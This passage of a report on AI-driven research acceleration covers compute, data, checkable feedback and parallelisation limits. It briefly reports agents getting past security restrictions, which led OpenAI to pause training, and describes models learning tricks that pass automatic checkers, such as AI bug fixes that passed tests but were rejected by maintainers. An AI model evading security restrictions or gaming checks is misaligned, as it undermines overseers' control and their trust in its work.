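### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of messy historical data would add little and that the debate needs experiments. Their proposals include giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much each discovers, and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they carry over reliably, experimental compute is a weaker bottleneck. They concede that the largest tests would need enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

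Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute across a laboratory's teams. This would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such a survey could show whether σ is near zero, because managers would then say that doubling the researchers alone achieves almost nothing. It would be much worse at distinguishing higher values. With equal weights, doubling the researchers increases research effort by 38% if σ is 0.7 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two. With a thousand times the labour, research effort increases about 4.5-fold if σ is 0.7 and 330-fold if it is 2.58. An informative experiment would therefore have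 to give some teams vastly more AI labour while keeping their chips fixed.

Laboratories could publish other useful data without running any experiments. Cunningham and colleagues want the missing breakdown of research spending by area and year, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. OpenAI released one relevant figure in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI considers AI labour worth some of the chips it could have used for experiments, but outsiders cannot tell how many chips it moved without knowing the starting share.

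In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiments among the things they wanted from laboratories. Published work covers only parts of the question. METR's NanoGPT test varied how much agents could spend, but it combined the cost of tokens with the cost of chips, so it can't show how well one replaces the other. The comparison of transformers with older LSTM models tested how an algorithm's advantage changes with scale, but only in runs far smaller than a frontier training run.

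## Training compute, money and power

Companies also need chips to train the models they release, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Critics argue that much past progress in software may have depended on this growth, and that the growth may slow as money, chips or electricity run short. If both are true, automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms while the models they train barely improve.

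### Gains that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on 230 models to estimate how much more efficient training had become. Its figures imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. It attributed about a fifth of the gain, counted in doublings, to the transformer.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements less than doubled training efficiency. Their effects also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM design gave a 7.9-fold gain together, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for better data and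 other untested factors, the total came to about 76-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In both designs, the error that a model could still get rid of fell as a power of training compute $T$:

$$\text{reducible error}\propto T^{-a}$$

The exponent $a$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute $T$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $T^{0.093/0.067}$, so the transformer's advantage grows roughly as $T^{0.39}$. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. An early transformer had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, which suggests that most later refinements help about equally at every scale.

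The balance between model size and training data also matters more in larger runs. On the historical trend for notable AI models, a training run in 2023 used about $1.3\times10^{22}$ calculations, though the largest runs used far more. At that size, the gains over an LSTM break down as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 8.5 |
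| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The full gain of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger. If the missing part came entirely from improvements that work at any scale, their share would fall to about 72%.

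The total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, though scale-dependent gains still make up most of the total. Few people have tried to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over eleven years, these rates compound to about 86-fold and 24,000-fold. In the paper's revised version, the rate along the trend for notable models is about 2.1-fold a year.

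These results also make it hard to say what "the rate of algorithmic progress" is. Suppose a company trains ever larger models that all use mixture-of-experts, a method that activates only part of a network for each token. Suppose also that the method always doubles efficiency. The company's algorithms improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but don't improve at all after the first model when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is unknowingly extrapolating growth in compute.

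Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues' paper may even understate the problem, because other studies found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts also grows with scale. Using an earlier, higher set of the paper's figures, it calculates that if training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ calculations between 2017 and 2025, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. The transformer alone would have accounted for almost all of that gain.

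All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover the shift to models that reason at length before answering, which was, by one estimate, equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at large scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward it, but nobody has measured this properly.

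### When better algorithms stop helping

Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that algorithmic efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$ simply multiply, so that capability is $C=A\cdot T$. Cunningham and colleagues think the scale results show conclusively that this is wrong. As an extreme alternative, they consider

$$C=\min(A,T)\cdot T$$

If a company's training compute stays at 10, in arbitrary units, the two versions give:

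| Algorithmic efficiency $A$ | $C=A\cdot T$ | $C=\min(A,T)\cdot T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Once $A$ passes 10, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency drops from one to zero, so better algorithms add nothing to capability unless training compute also grows. If $A$ is 100, for example, doubling training compute to 20 raises capability from 100 to 400. Without more compute, the core feedback loop stops whatever the value of $r$, because even a brilliant discovery doesn't make the next generation of researchers any better.

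Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply to this objection. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their companies were doing large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that would work well only at a scale they couldn't afford, and no way to test them. With a fixed training budget, they would look for ways to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

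The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support. Training on a fixed set of eight chips became more than 20 times faster, or roughly fivefold a year, much faster than the historical rate of 1.5-fold a year at small scale. But part of the gain came from using the chips more fully, which Gundlach and colleagues' measure leaves out. The speedrun also began with many easy improvements available, and a record on one small model may not make a frontier model more capable.

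Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worth using, nobody knows how useful the next set will be. If a software intelligence explosion began after training runs had grown 100,000-fold, it might draw on methods that do nothing useful today. Scale dependence is therefore compatible with a later explosion, but this argument gives little support for expecting one on today's chips.

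### How a compute slowdown changes the forecasts

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay the milestones on METR's chart. They assume that time horizons depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that better algorithms come only from experimental compute $K$. Writing $g$ for growth rates and $h$ for the time horizon, they get

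$$g_h=\kappa\left(g_T+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_K\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. They estimate it at about 0.45, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by a little over a third. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ measures returns to experimental compute rather than labour. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

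The estimate of future compute is based on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. These imply growth near the historical rate until about 2028 and slower after that.

| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One week, with diminishing returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
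| One month | 80% | 7 years |

The slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after it begins. It hardly affects milestones reached before 2028.

The forecast gives research labour no role, so it rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption and can't count as evidence against one. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they didn't add a workforce of AI researchers that grows as the models improve, which is what proponents of short timelines expect.

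They tested one part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how well developers had balanced model size and data. The fit is good, but it rests on only two families, and the largest models showed some levelling off. If that reflects a real fall in the returns to compute, the longer delays in the table are more realistic.

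The forecast now looks less secure. It relies on horizons and compute both having grown at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, but horizons have doubled about every three or four months since 2024. For the two to stay proportional, growth in research and training compute would have had to speed up by a similar amount. The companies publish too little about recent training runs to show whether it did. If it didn't, something other than compute has caused part of the growth in horizons, perhaps reinforcement learning or AI's help with research, and a slowdown in compute growth would slow horizons less than the table suggests.

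### Paying for growth

The economist Basil Halperin, a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, argues that AI companies could "run out of GDP" because the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for ever larger investments in AI research. His paper on this was still forthcoming in September 2026, but Anthropic's spending illustrates the argument. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and, according to Epoch AI, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If its spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $640 billion in 2028 and $10 trillion in 2030, around a third of current US GDP.

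Nobody expects one company to spend that much, so growth at this rate has to end within a few years unless AI makes the economy much larger first. But a forecast of transformative AI by 2028 only requires the growth to continue for two more years. The limit on spending is therefore a weak objection to the very shortest timelines, but a much stronger reason to think that if AI hasn't transformed the economy by about 2030, it may take a long time to do so.

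AI can also help pay for its own growth. Better models earn more, the revenue buys more training compute, and the compute produces better models. If $Y$ is a company's revenue, the strength of this loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model is

$$\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,T}$$

AI companies can spend revenue from more capable models on training compute, which raises capability further. If, for illustration, 1% more capability brings in 0.8% more revenue, training compute grows in proportion to revenue, and 1% more training compute adds 0.5% to capability, then the initial 1% gain leads to a further 0.4%. Similar loops run through data, experimental compute and inference compute. Their effects add to those of the core software feedback loop, so together they could sustain an acceleration even if better software alone couldn't. The revenue loop is slower because a company has to win customers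 and build data centres before it can train with more compute.

AI labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown even faster, but outside investors still pay for most of what the labs spend. Growth therefore depends heavily on investors' expectations, which could change much faster than revenue. But investors who expected an explosion might pay for far more growth than current sales would justify.

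### Chips, electricity and local opposition

The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter is still growing very fast, but its growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may just reflect a gap before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, show up in its sales.

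Frontier training runs have been growing faster than the hardware they run on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grow fivefold a year while those systems grow 2.5-fold, then after three years the runs will need eight times as much computation from each unit of capacity. Companies can manage this for a while by training for longer, using chips more efficiently or linking several sites, but not indefinitely. Even without a chip shortage, growth in training compute would probably have to slow towards the rate of hardware growth.

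Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. Supply can still rise quickly when a new design arrives. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s.

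Capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The number of automated researchers could therefore grow faster than the size of the training runs that make them smarter.

All these chips need electricity. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s, needs about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost some $35 billion. A single quarter's TPU shipments would fill nearly three such sites, or somewhat fewer if the new chips use less power for the same work. The largest cloud companies have been willing to pay so far, and their capital spending quadrupled in the three years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. But that is about 1.6-fold a year, much slower than the growth in spending at Anthropic or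 OpenAI. These laboratories can grow faster than the companies that build their data centres only by taking a larger share of what those companies build.

Local opposition is a newer obstacle. Citing The Economist, Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That sum would pay for about two and a half sites like New Carlisle. So far, this is a small loss for an industry growing this fast, particularly if developers can move rejected projects elsewhere. Opposition would matter much more if whole states or regional grids began to refuse large new connections.

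Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026, after incidents in which its agents got past security restrictions. Such pauses delay AI for as long as companies or governments keep them in place, but they aren't evidence of what is technically possible. Many forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so anyone using their forecasts to estimate when transformative AI will actually arrive has to account for the chance of a slowdown.

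### Automated research on a fixed training budget

If training compute stopped growing on the day AI took over all AI research, a company could still get a one-off boost by moving chips from experiments to training. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs used about a tenth of research and development compute, so a run could in principle grow up to tenfold, but only if the company stopped all its experiments.

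Further gains would have to come from algorithms that work at the existing scale. Dividing the logarithm of the annual rate of progress by the logarithm of annual staff growth, which Tadepalli puts at 2.4-fold, gives a rough estimate of $r$ for such algorithms. If progress is 2.5-fold a year, the rate at the frontier, $r$ is about 1.05, close to the threshold for an explosion. If it is 1.5-fold, the rate at small scale, $r$ is only 0.46.

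The lower figure is probably too pessimistic. The staff count covers everyone at the frontier companies, few of whom were trying to improve small training runs, and the two growth rates come from different periods. But it shows how much weaker the case for a software intelligence explosion could be if past progress depended on scale. If $r$ is 0.46 and the first doubling of software quality takes a month, the formula from Forethought's earlier example implies that the next three take about two, five and eleven months. Software would improve eightfold in about eight months, but reaching sixteenfold would take more than a year and a half. As in that example, there could still be a short, dramatic burst of progress, but not an explosion.

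Automated researchers could also make existing models cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate line of research with its own feedback loop, in which lower running costs allow more copies to work on finding further savings. This loop doesn't need larger training runs, and it could make acceleration self-sustaining even if the core loop were slightly too weak to do so alone.

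For that to happen, the extra copies would also have to discover better training methods. In METR's NanoGPT test, agents quickly reached a point where spending more on them achieved almost nothing, which suggests that adding copies would do little to improve training methods at present. If that remains true, the cost of running a model could fall faster and faster without its abilities improving. The company would then have an enormous and very cheap workforce of copies, all about as capable as the original.

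## Data and reliable feedback

An automated workforce also needs data to train its successors, and for years this data was mostly text written by people. Critics raise three objections. Human text may run short. Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may have come from better data, which automated researchers might not be able to keep supplying. And AI may improve slowly at work whose results nobody can check quickly, however good its algorithms get.

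### The supply of human text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues projected that AI companies would be training models on roughly the entire stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. They add that people may struggle to write useful examples for superhuman systems.

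The period Villalobos and colleagues projected has begun without any obvious slowdown in AI. This doesn't refute their projection, which was about text, because companies have found other things to train on, including data that models generate and tasks that a program can check. Pretraining still depends heavily on text, though. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, warns that pretraining progress will stall if artificial data add little, since careful selection can improve a fixed collection only so far. The post gives no particular reason to expect artificial data to add little, but it didn't test them.

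Better algorithms could also stretch the supply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* argued that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a better method does the same job as more data. If $D$ is the amount of text and $a$ is how much a method gets out of each unit, then

$$\text{effective data}=a\times D$$

A company that wants ten times the effective data but can find only twice as much text needs methods that get five times as much out of each word. On this view, data won't become a bottleneck as long as the amount models learn from each word grows fast enough.

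### Better data or better algorithms

Forecasters usually call an improvement algorithmic if more compute doesn't explain it. That includes improvements from better data, so Epoch AI concedes that the term is "a bit of a misnomer". Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data account for a large part of algorithmic progress. His main example compares Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Their designs and training setups are almost identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks.

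Millidge calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes a proper test, which is to train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment of this kind, using public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ calculations, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold.

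The split between models and data is less clear than these two figures suggest. Multiplied together, the two savings would be about 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 model and text to those of 2025 saved only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If both separate figures start from the 2019 combination, each share depends on which saving is counted first. Counting the data first leaves only about 1.25-fold for the models, while counting the models first leaves about 4-fold for the data, barely more than the models' 3.7-fold.

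Each training run was also more than a thousand times smaller than that of a typical notable model in 2023. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful data selection may help them more than it helps large ones. A test on small runs also can't detect the benefit of the many improvements in model design that made huge training runs possible. The experiment therefore supports Millidge's claim at small scale but provides little evidence about frontier models.

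Even if Millidge is right, progress on data could continue when AI takes over the research. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements by training models on different selections of text and comparing them. But most of the collections in the experiment were selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from that archive will eventually yield little further improvement.

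Other improvements in data depend on paying people. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies, at around $1 billion each, and believes most of it comes from large AI laboratories. Doctors and other experts write questions and record their reasoning. Millidge moved towards longer timelines partly because covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. He also suspects that systems that need so much help lack something essential to learning. However, he sees signs that real algorithmic improvements have started to matter more.

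### Learning from answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't require a human example of every good answer. In a simple version:

1. The developers collect tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems with tests or mathematical problems with known answers.
2. The model makes several attempts at each task, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
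3. The program scores each attempt, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
5. The improved model tries again, and the developers add harder tasks as it masters the old ones.

If $s_i$ is the score of attempt $y_i$, $\bar{s}$ the average score in the group, and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces that attempt, training changes the parameters in proportion to

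$$\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the direction of change that makes attempt $y_i$ more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25.

If all eight attempts fail, every attempt's weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 25% of the time gets at least one success in about 90% of groups of eight, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets one in fewer than 1%. Millidge thinks the method began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed sometimes. The method therefore builds on human text and doesn't fully replace it.

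Code suits the method because tests often run in seconds. In mathematics, a program can compare an answer with the known one or check a whole proof written in a formal language. The method also suits much of AI research, where a program can time a training run or measure the finished model's error. Chan and colleagues note that agents can quickly test changes and identify which ones speed up their own progress. The agents' attempts also supply new training data without using up human text.

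Tasks with reliable checkers are what is scarce instead. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites the company Mechanize, which builds training tasks and says each one takes an engineer a week and addresses a single failure seen in a frontier model. AI systems that write code well could presumably build such tasks much faster, but somebody still has to know what counts as success.

### Where checking breaks down

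In biology, Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend more on real-world feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. Noise alone can be a serious problem. Suppose one treatment works 50% of the time and another 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need to try each about 1,600 times to tell reliably which is better. If each trial takes months and costs thousands of dollars, an AI model has very little data to learn from.

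Fast checkers can be wrong as well. Suppose that 2% of a model's attempts at a hard task are right, and that the checker also passes 2% of the wrong ones. Almost half of the rewarded attempts would then be wrong. If half the attempts were right, only about 2% of the rewarded ones would be wrong. An imperfect checker therefore does the most harm on the hardest tasks, where the model has the most to learn. Training also reinforces whatever trick got a wrong attempt past the checker. Reed's example is the AI-written bug fixes that passed automated tests but that maintainers rejected in METR's review.

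Many jobs have no agreed way to score the work. Experts disagree about which business strategy or research question is best, and a good choice can still turn out badly. A company can use another model to grade answers, as Anthropic did in its test of research judgement, but training on those grades would teach a model to produce answers that get high grades, whether or not the grades are correct.

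### When only some abilities accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by dividing AI capability into two kinds. Narrow capability, $C_1$, is the ability to improve algorithms, and broad capability, $C_2$, is the ability to do other economically valuable work. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is the same as before, with $C_1$ in place of $C$, and doesn't depend on $C_2$. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving algorithms even if it made little progress at running a company or treating patients.

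For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep raising it. Cunningham and colleagues write this condition as

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C_1}\,\varepsilon_{C_1,A}+\frac{d\log\varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A}>1$$

They call the last term a superelasticity. It is negative if each further 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds less to broad capability than the previous 1% did. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.12 and the superelasticity is −0.2, so that all three add up to 0.92. By the time algorithms are 100 times as efficient, they are improving 74% faster than at the start, but broad capability is improving 31% more slowly.

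The superelasticity could be negative if making models larger were enough for them to beat people at optimising algorithms, but a lack of data held them back at practical work. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform humans at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They admit that dividing tasks so cleanly is a strong simplification. Faster progress on easily checked work would probably include much of mathematics and programming, so it would affect the economy, though very unevenly. Progress might also spread to work that is harder to check.

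Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence points to a superelasticity near zero for AI capability as a whole. But they measure capability with the ECI, which wouldn't show AI falling behind at work that no benchmark covers.

### Superintelligence from a closed data centre

Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce general superintelligence, because AI systems get good at what they practise and companies lack the data for them to practise most things. Plenty of books explain how to negotiate, but few record what negotiators did at each step and how it turned out. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the program. Reed compares learning other jobs from text to learning chess from commentary instead of games.

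Proponents often reply that AI will learn to get more from each example, but Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are no examples. He doubts that simulations would help either, since researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether success in a simulation carried over to the outside world. Some of the necessary information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist yet. Reed therefore thinks AI companies will have to collect the data by deploying their systems throughout the economy. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects an isolated AI to get better at its own tests while gaining much less real ability.

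This objection may set too high a standard for AI. Human managers can't predict what customers will choose either, and an AI system that only matched the best of them could still transform the economy. People also become competent at new jobs without practising them thousands of times.

A stronger reply is that automated researchers might discover a more general learning method. A system that learned a new job as quickly as a capable person wouldn't have to practise it in the data centre first. Reed objects that researchers couldn't tell a good general method from a bad one without a diverse set of real problems to test them on.

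A company could train a learning method on some kinds of checkable task and then test it on very different ones, such as unfamiliar games or software. This would identify methods that learn quickly from clear feedback, but it wouldn't show whether they also learn from rare, ambiguous feedback. Nobody yet knows whether learning well from clear feedback makes a system good at learning from the other kind.

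If Reed is right, general superintelligence won't emerge suddenly from a closed laboratory. He doesn't think it is impossible, though, and it could still develop through widespread use of AI. AI companies already sell their systems widely, and the data they collect from customers could make AI more capable. Like the revenue loop, this process may be much slower than one that runs entirely inside a laboratory, because it depends on how quickly customers adopt AI and whether they share their data.

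### Checked and unchecked mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, largely the work of an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

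In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Readers of these proofs don't have to trust the model, but they do have to check that the Lean code proves what the paper claims. For example, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean and written proofs in OpenAI's separate solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

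Human readers have to check the remaining manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of these a day after the release because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another fourteen. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, in some of the proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

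Checking the proofs is much slower than producing them. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in late November that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, was still awaiting verification. A number theorist whose work the result simplifies said he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof.

A separate proof may have confirmed one of the best-known claims in the release. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, one manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, and 72news.ru reports that researchers have since verified it. If that proof is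 correct, OpenAI's weaker statement is true even if its own proof is flawed.

The model seems to have been much better at proving things than at explaining them. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the texts AI slop. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A computer can check a proof but not whether an explanation helps a reader. This gap is roughly what a narrow acceleration would look like, although OpenAI may simply have put little effort into the writing.

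A correct proof is also not necessarily an important one. OpenAI later claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a highly critical blog post, says that the reviewers mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims, and that the work contains few of the new ideas the subject needs. Several of the 372 problems are so specific that some mathematicians suspect the model itself chose them. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. If the model did choose them, and they turn out to be good questions, that would be some evidence of the judgement critics think AI lacks.

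### Evidence about transfer

Chan and colleagues think the key question about data is how widely learning from checkable tasks generalises. Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that such learning would lead to more than piecemeal progress. He thought AI companies would have shown that evidence by then if they had it.

The mathematics release could provide a small test. If experts found few errors in a random sample of the proofs that no computer had checked, the model's ability would extend at least a little beyond automatic checking. The sample would have to come from the whole release before anyone chose which proofs to formalise, because OpenAI may have formalised the easiest first. But unchecked proofs are very similar to checked ones, so success would reveal little about the model's ability in medicine or management.

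A company could run a better test by giving one of two identical models extra practice on code and mathematics. Experts who didn't know which model was which would compare their work in fields where neither had practised, and the company would repeat the test over several generations of models. If each gain in checkable work kept bringing a similar gain in the other fields, the distinction between narrow and broad capability would matter much less. If the gains in those fields kept shrinking, that would support Reed. The test would need many experts and tasks because human judgments are noisy too, as METR found with the maintainers.

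## Steps that take time and cannot be run in parallel

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips and data would have to do some of its research in order. Suppose a new training method takes ten experiments to develop, each experiment lasts a day, and researchers can't design one until they see the result of the one before. The work then takes ten days, whether one researcher does it or a million do. A huge team could try to run every possible sequence in advance, but ten options at each step would make ten billion sequences. If much of AI research works like this, an automated workforce could be thousands of times larger than today's without being much faster.

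Extra researchers can also waste effort by duplicating discoveries, which economists account for with a parameter, λ. Better coordination reduces this duplication, but it can't supply a result that doesn't exist yet or shorten a fixed wait, such as a three-month training run. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers a Manhattan Project for general AI, warned that money speeds up a project less when its steps depend on each other or its tests take a long time. Chan and colleagues accept that long training runs could limit the pace of progress even if the improvement from each generation of AI to the next keeps growing.

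### A ceiling on useful researchers

In the equation for software growth, $dA/dt=A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, enough research labour $E$ can produce any speed of progress, even if λ is small, and infinite labour would produce infinite progress at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to simulate an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors, in which growth becomes infinite within six years.

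In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), who heads Epoch AI's economics work, argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. He therefore proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or "parallelization technology". He uses this term for the tools that let many researchers divide up work and combine their results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

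A simple way to add his ceiling to the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{1-\beta}\min(E,P)^{\lambda}$$

where $P$ is the most research labour that a laboratory can use productively at once. Suppose that $P$ rises by $m$ per cent whenever software quality $A$ rises by 1%. Once the ceiling binds, the percentage growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda m-\beta}$, so progress accelerates only if $m$ is greater than $\beta/\lambda$, or $1/r$.

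Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual prediction of an explosion still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate.

With Chan and colleagues' averages, $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$, the dividing line between doublings that get shorter and doublings that get longer is an $m$ of about 0.72. They calculated that, with no ceiling, the first nine doublings of software quality would take about 17 months. If $m$ is 0.85 and the ceiling binds from the start, those doublings take about 26 months. If $m$ is 0.5, each doubling takes about 24% longer than the last, although $r$ is still 1.39.

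These values of $m$ are invented, because Trammell gives no estimate and says the question "has barely been studied". We can't estimate $m$ from past growth either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that research effort grew by an average of only 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, and Trammell thinks methods for working in parallel usually kept up. As long as $E$ stayed below $P$, progress depended only on $E$, so the data are consistent with any ceiling higher than the workforce of the time. Simple estimates of $r$ also assume that software improves at a steady rate, but Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the rate to stay steady if self-improvement takes hold.

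*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests a milder version of the same problem, in which AI researchers do the most parallelisable tasks first, so λ falls as their numbers grow. The paper holds λ at 0.75 and calculates that a decade of rapid growth in AI researchers would bring more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress. A falling λ would reduce that figure by an unknown amount.

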